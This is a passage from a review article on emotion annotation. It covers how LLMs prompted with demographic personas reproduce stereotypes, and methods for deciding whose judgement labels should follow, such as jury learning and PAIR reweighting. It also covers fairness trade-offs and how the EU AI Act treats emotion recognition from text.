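| Man | 93% | 51% | 88% | 85% |
| Woman | 49% | 81% | 98% | 46% |

When responding as a woman, the model missed half of the anger and answered "sadness" about twice as often as it should have. When responding as a man, it answered "anger" nearly twice as often as it should have. These errors show that the model's assumptions about gender made it worse at recognizing what people had felt. ISEAR cannot show whether men are angry more often in daily life, because the survey asked every participant to recall a time they had felt angry.

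Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025), in *From Anger to Joy*, did the same with 110 nationalities and four small models. The models chose shame more often for people from Asia and the Pacific, fear and joy more often for Africans, and embarrassment more often for Western Europeans. Asked about a heated discussion with a spouse over a new house, Llama 3.2 answered "shame" as a Chinese person, "frustration" as an Indian and "anxiety" as an American. Its explanation for the Chinese answer cited Confucian values of family unity. Some people in China would doubtless give that answer, but a model that gives it for all of them leaves out those who would answer differently.

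Kamruzzaman and colleagues could compare the models with writers from 16 countries. The models recognized joy in 85% to 98% of the joyful texts, depending on the country. For shame, the figure ranged from 20% in Australia and the United States to 65% in Malawi. The higher figure does not necessarily mean the models are better at identifying Malawians' emotions, because a model that answers "shame" too readily for some nationalities will find more of the shame in their texts but also report shame where there is none.

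The researchers then added the writer's gender to the prompt and report that this mainly improved the match for emotions that fit gender stereotypes, such as anger in men and fear in women. In their figures, adding "female" raised accuracy for fear by exactly 0.05 in all 16 countries, and adding "male" lowered it by exactly 0.01 in every country. Separate results from 16 groups of people would normally vary more, so the figures need checking.

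### Examples instead of descriptions

A prompt can also contain some of a person's earlier answers. Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) tested this with six GoEmotions annotators in *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*. They gave each of six models 45 labelled comments as examples, then asked for labels on new comments. The examples carried one annotator's own labels in some runs and the merged labels in others, but the comments and their order stayed the same. The researchers sorted the emotions into seven groups to keep the task manageable.

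The models often predicted individual annotators' labels better than the merged labels. Chochlakis and colleagues ranked seven sets of labels, six from individual annotators and one merged, by how well each model predicted them. The merged set came fifth or sixth for five of the models and second for the other. A BERT-based classifier still predicted the merged labels better than any of the language models, so merging cannot be the only reason for the models' poor results.

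Some of the annotators whom the model matched best were those who disagreed most with the merged labels. Across GoEmotions and a dataset of moral judgements, the researchers calculated 24 correlations between an annotator's agreement with the merged labels and either the model's score for that annotator or the improvement from the examples. Seventeen were negative, six of them significantly, and one was significantly positive.

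Chochlakis and colleagues think that models ignore merged labels as noise because the labels are inconsistent, with different annotators winning the vote on different comments. Their evidence is correlational, and other explanations are possible. For example, GoEmotions annotators differ in how many emotions they tick, and a person with simple habits is easier to predict. The study also used only 171 GoEmotions test comments, and its newest model was GPT-4o mini. It counts anyone with unusual answers as a dissenter, so the results do not show that models favour a minority group.

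Still, examples look more promising than descriptions, as they did for the winning system in the 2025 competition on disagreement. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a behavioural experiment in which prompted models matched the spread of people's choices poorly, but models trained further on relevant examples matched it well. Both methods need real answers from the people concerned, so they can reduce the need for human labels but not remove it.

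### Tests of newer models

Most of these experiments used models that are now old or small. Occhipinti and colleagues included newer open models, such as Qwen 3 and OLMo 3, but none of the studies in this section tested a leading model of late 2026.

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open models on GoEmotions, and concluded that they reproduce emotion labels but not people's uncertainty about them. The prompt asked for the emotions in a text without naming any group, so the study measures general disagreement, not differences between groups.

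*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to an attitude survey with those of real people. On religiosity, a person's country had about three times as much weight in the model's answers as in people's (0.199 against 0.064). A model that relies this heavily on a few facts about a person will make people from the same country look more alike than they are. On political interest, however, the most important detail had less weight in the model's answers than in people's. The survey also asked about attitudes rather than emotions in a text, so the results may not apply to emotion annotation.

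Researchers could use the small public sample of Polish customer reviews for a first test on readers' emotions. They could ask a current model to answer as each reader, add placebo prompts, and check whether its ratings for older and younger readers differ in the same way as the real readers' ratings.

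## When a system must give one answer, whose judgement should decide?

A team usually has to turn annotators' answers into one action, even if it has every answer or a model that imitates the annotators well. If 40% of readers see despair in a message, a crisis line still has to answer it first or leave it in the queue. Fleisig and colleagues themselves raise this serious practical objection to perspectivism. They point out that models typically give a single output, and that researchers can measure its quality only by comparing it with the merged label. Developers who keep every judgement may therefore still end up testing against the majority vote.

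The objection doesn't apply to a personalized filter, which can treat the same post differently for each user. But when one action affects everybody, somebody has to choose whose judgement counts. If the developer doesn't choose, the default is the majority opinion of whoever happened to label the data.

### Five possible standards

| Standard | Who supplies the labels | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
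| The author's own report | writers, who say what they felt | the text may not show it, and some writers won't say |
| The author's community | readers who share the writer's dialect or background | somebody must decide which community counts |
| The likely readers | the people who will receive the message or act on it | they may misread the writer |
| The general population | a sample that matches the population | most of the sample may know little about the context |
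| A written rule | trained annotators who apply it | its author cannot foresee every case |

An invented example illustrates how far these can diverge. A woman writes, "Fourth day with no heating and nobody picks up. I'm so done lol." She sends it to a crisis line, which wants to answer people in despair first, and to her energy company, which passes angry complaints to senior staff. The answers below are also invented. A group's answer is "yes" if more than half of its members say yes.

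| Standard | Crisis line: answer first? | Complaints queue: pass to senior staff? |
|---|---|---|
| The author's own report | yes: she says she felt desperate | no: she says she was exhausted, not angry |
| The author's community | no: 3 of 10 see despair | no: 4 of 10 see anger |
| The likely readers | yes: 6 of 10 counsellors see despair | yes: 8 of 10 complaints staff see anger |
| The general population | no: 2 of 10 see despair | yes: 6 of 10 see anger |
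| A written rule | no: it requires a mention of death or self-harm | yes: it covers any heating failure longer than 48 hours |

The crisis line wants to know how the writer feels, so her own report is the natural standard. The line cannot wait for that report before deciding, but it could train a classifier on what earlier texters said in a follow-up survey. People who reply may not be typical, and those in the greatest danger may be the least likely to reply. Counsellors' judgements are easier to collect, but a classifier trained on them will reproduce their mistakes.

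Readers from the writer's community can correct outsiders' misreadings, which is why Dorn and colleagues relied on in-group annotators for tweets in African American English. With "I'm so done lol", though, their familiarity may mislead them, because people who say it every day are used to hearing it as a joke.

For the energy company, the right standard depends on why it wants to detect anger. If it wants to spare junior staff from hostile messages, the staff's judgement of the messages matters most. If it wants to find customers who are about to leave, it needs to know what the customers feel. If it wants to prioritise people without heating, the written rule does this better than any emotion label.

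A sample of the general population suits research on how the public reads a text. It is harder to defend for decisions about individuals because, as Fleisig and colleagues argue, people are not equally well informed about a message or equally affected by the decision. Customers can read and challenge a written rule, and guidelines that impose one standard make annotators more consistent. But a rule based on certain words will miss despair expressed in other words.

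### How much doubt is enough?

The choice of standard does not settle how many people must see an emotion before the system acts. Suppose the crisis line thinks that overlooking a desperate person is 20 times as bad as answering somebody else too early. If *p* is the probability that the writer is desperate, the line should answer first whenever

20 × *p* > 1 − *p*

which means whenever *p* is above 1/21, or about 5%. If the line treated the shares in the table as probabilities, all three groups of readers would now support answering first, and only the written rule would leave the message in the queue. For the complaints queue, where the two mistakes cost about the same, the threshold stays near one half and the choice of standard still decides the outcome.

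However, the share of readers who see despair in a message is not the probability that its writer is desperate. If 2 in 10 readers see despair, the true proportion of desperate writers among those who send such messages could be 2% or 60%, and only data on the writers can establish the figure.

### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, propose that developers state openly whose judgement a classifier follows. Their method builds on models that predict each annotator's answer. The developer chooses the make-up of a jury, usually of 12 people, and the system then reaches a verdict on each new text in four steps:

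1. It predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate the text.
2. It fills the 12 seats at random with annotators who fit the developer's description, such as six women and six men.
3. It averages the jurors' predicted ratings, or takes their majority vote if the question is yes or no.
4. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and returns the median result.

The system also reports how many of the juries would have decided differently. A developer can change the jury's makeup to suit the subject, for example by giving women more seats for posts about harassment of women. The developer can also ask for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict.

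Gordon and colleagues tested the method on the toxicity of online comments, not on emotion. Their dataset has 107,620 comments. Five annotators rated each one, from a pool of 17,280 people who mostly rated about 20 comments each. The table shows the average error in predicting an individual's rating on a scale from 0 to 4.

| What the model learned from | All annotators | Black annotators | Asian annotators |
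|---|---|---|---|
| Merged labels | 0.90 | 1.12 | 0.83 |
| Individual ratings, with each person's groups and identity | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

A version given only the annotators' groups had an overall error of 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about individual annotators, as in Orlikowski and colleagues' experiments. The difference between Black and Asian annotators almost disappeared.

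The researchers then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of the results. On average, 74% of a comment's annotators in the original dataset were White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as that dataset would imply. The juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 14% of comments.

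Gordon and colleagues attribute this change to the more diverse juries. But the standard classifier was also a different and less accurate model, so some verdicts might have changed even with a jury that matched the original annotators. Running the jury model with both kinds of jury would separate the two causes. The 14% figure also doesn't measure whether the new decisions were better, because that depends on whose judgement should count.

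Giving a group more seats may change less than a developer expects. Suppose that 60% of a minority group and 20% of everybody else see anger in a comment. If the group has six of the 12 seats, the jury casts 4.8 votes for "anger" on average (6 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.2), short of the seven needed for a majority. The group would need 11 seats before most juries found the comment angry. If the developer required only four votes, about 80% of the evenly split juries would find it angry. Both the number of votes required and the allocation of seats therefore affect whose judgement counts.

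The jurors' responses are also predictions, based on perhaps 20 ratings per juror, and the real people do not rate the new comment. When a group has too few annotators to fill its seats on the jury, the system does not simulate the jury and prompts the developer to collect more data.

### Reweighting the annotators

If a developer wants the general population to decide, but some groups are scarce among the annotators, survey statistics offers a simpler correction. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, adapt it to training data. Each group's labels get a weight:

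weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the annotators

Suppose a population is half younger and half older people, but six younger people and three older people label a text. The weight is 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75 for each younger person and 0.5 / 0.333 = 1.5 for each older person. Only the ratio matters, so the developer can multiply both weights by 4/3 to get 1 and 2. PAIR then copies labels to match the weights, so each older person's label appears twice.

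| | Younger people who see anger | Older people who see anger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 1 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| After copying | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 7 of 12 (58%) |

A majority vote now returns "anger" instead of "no anger". Reweighting removes the imbalance between groups, but it makes the result depend more heavily on the only three older people in the data. If one of them had clicked "anger" by mistake, the correct share of "anger" labels after copying would be 5 of 12, or 42%, and the vote would return "no anger".

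Reweighting also cannot represent a group that nobody recruited. If no older person labelled the text, their share of the annotators is zero, so the formula divides by zero and there are no labels to weight. GoEmotions' annotators were all Indian, so no weights could make their labels represent American readers.

Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR in a simulation based on 3,000 tweets that people had labelled for offensive language and hate speech. The simulated population had equal numbers of strict and lenient annotators. In different versions, the strict ones were 5 to 30 percentage points more likely than average to call a tweet offensive, and the lenient ones were less likely by the same amount. The researchers trained classifiers on balanced labels, on labels from a group with too many lenient annotators, and on unbalanced labels corrected with PAIR.

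For offensive language, the unbalanced labels made the classifier's probabilities less accurate, and the error grew as the two types of annotator differed more. PAIR brought their accuracy close to that of the classifier trained on balanced labels. F1 scores hardly changed, partly because the imbalance changes the majority answer only for tweets near the 50% mark. With six lenient and three strict annotators who each differ from the average by 30 points, the share of "offensive" labels falls by only 10 points (6 × 30 − 3 × 30, divided by 9).

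For hate speech, which made up about 17% of the labels, PAIR helped on ambiguous tweets but not on the full set. This is discouraging for emotion, because annotators mark emotions such as fear and disgust even less often.

The simulation also assumes that the developer knows exactly which groups disagree. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that weighting reduces bias only if the traits used for weighting are related to the labels. Since age, gender and ethnicity explain so little of the disagreement among real annotators, weighting by them will probably change real labels much less than it changed the simulated ones.

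### Equal errors or faithful judgements?

A developer may want a system to make mistakes equally often about every group of writers, and also to judge each group's messages the way members of that group do. These aims can conflict. Gordon and colleagues treat them as separate, the first about the outcomes people receive and the second about who has a say in the decision.

Suppose 100 writers from group A and 100 from group B each send a message and report that they were not angry. Any flag for anger is then a false positive by the writers' own account. Readers from group A see anger in 10 of their own group's messages, and readers from group B see it in 25 of theirs.

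| What the system does | False positives, group A | False positives, group B | Messages on which it overrules the group's readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows each group's own readers | 10% | 25% | none |
| Equalizes the rates by flagging fewer messages from B | 10% | 10% | at least 15, from B |
| Equalizes the rates by flagging more messages from A | 25% | 25% | at least 15, from A |

No system can achieve both aims here. A system could achieve both if each group's readers misjudged their own writers equally often, but developers cannot count on that. In the enISEAR data, for example, readers misjudged men's texts more often than women's. Equal rates are also not enough, since the system in the last row has them but is worse for group A and no better for group B.

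A similar conflict arises when readers share one filter. Suppose younger readers find 20 of 100 posts angry, and older readers find those 20 and another 20 angry. If the filter flags the 20 posts that both groups find angry and 10 that only older readers do, each group disagrees with it about 10 posts. If it flags only the 20 that both groups find angry, younger readers never disagree with it, but older readers disagree about 20 posts. When four fifths of the users are younger, flagging 20 posts leads to an average of 4 disagreements per user, compared with 10 for flagging 30, which treats the two groups equally.

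According to Xu and Jurgens, most fairness evaluations in this field are descriptive rather than normative. Researchers report how large a gap is, but not whether it is acceptable or which aim should take priority. A reasonable approach is to ask who a mistake would harm. On a crisis line or in a surveillance program, it would harm the writer, so the priority should be error rates that are low and similar across groups when measured against writers' own reports. In a filter that protects people from upsetting posts, the readers have a better claim to decide.

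### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates emotion recognition but mostly leaves out text. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data", such as facial images or voice recordings. The European Commission (2026) uses this definition in its guidelines on the Act's transparency rules. Under this definition, a classifier that analyses only the words of a message is not an emotion recognition system.

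The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Earlier Commission guidelines confirm that the ban does not cover inferring emotions from written text, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points out in *Prohibited practices* that these guidelines are not binding. One example of what the Act forbids is a call centre that tracks its employees' anger through webcams and voice recognition, according to the law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*. The ban would not stop the call centre from looking for anger in what employees type. Yet either tool can give a manager a false record of employees' anger.

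The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the changes made in July 2026.

| Rule | Emotion from face or voice | Emotion from text alone | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in workplaces and schools | yes, with exceptions | no | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform the people exposed | yes, except in some law enforcement | no | 2 August 2026 |
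| High-risk rules, including data quality | yes, if the system is not banned | only if its use is high-risk for another reason | 2 December 2027 |

A text classifier can be high-risk under the Act because of its use. The listed uses include selecting job applicants, evaluating workers and classifying emergency calls, whatever kind of data the system analyses. A crisis line's classifier might therefore be covered, depending on the service, while one that sorts customer complaints normally would not. Data protection law applies to both.

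The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the December 2027 date. It also exempts most high-risk systems already in use by then, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

Developers of high-risk systems will have to look for, prevent and correct biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. Article 10 of the Act also requires their data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors for the system's purpose. To meet the last requirement for emotion labels, a developer must decide what counts as an error, because most readers may agree on a label that the writer says is wrong.

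To check for bias, a developer may need sensitive data such as people's ethnicity. The 2026 regulation allows developers to use such data in exceptional cases, including for systems that are not high-risk, if other data would not be enough. The developer must protect the data, not share them with other parties, and delete them once the bias has been corrected. Perspectivists would like annotators' ethnicity to be published beside their answers, but a team could not do this under the exception. It would need another legal basis, such as the annotators' consent.
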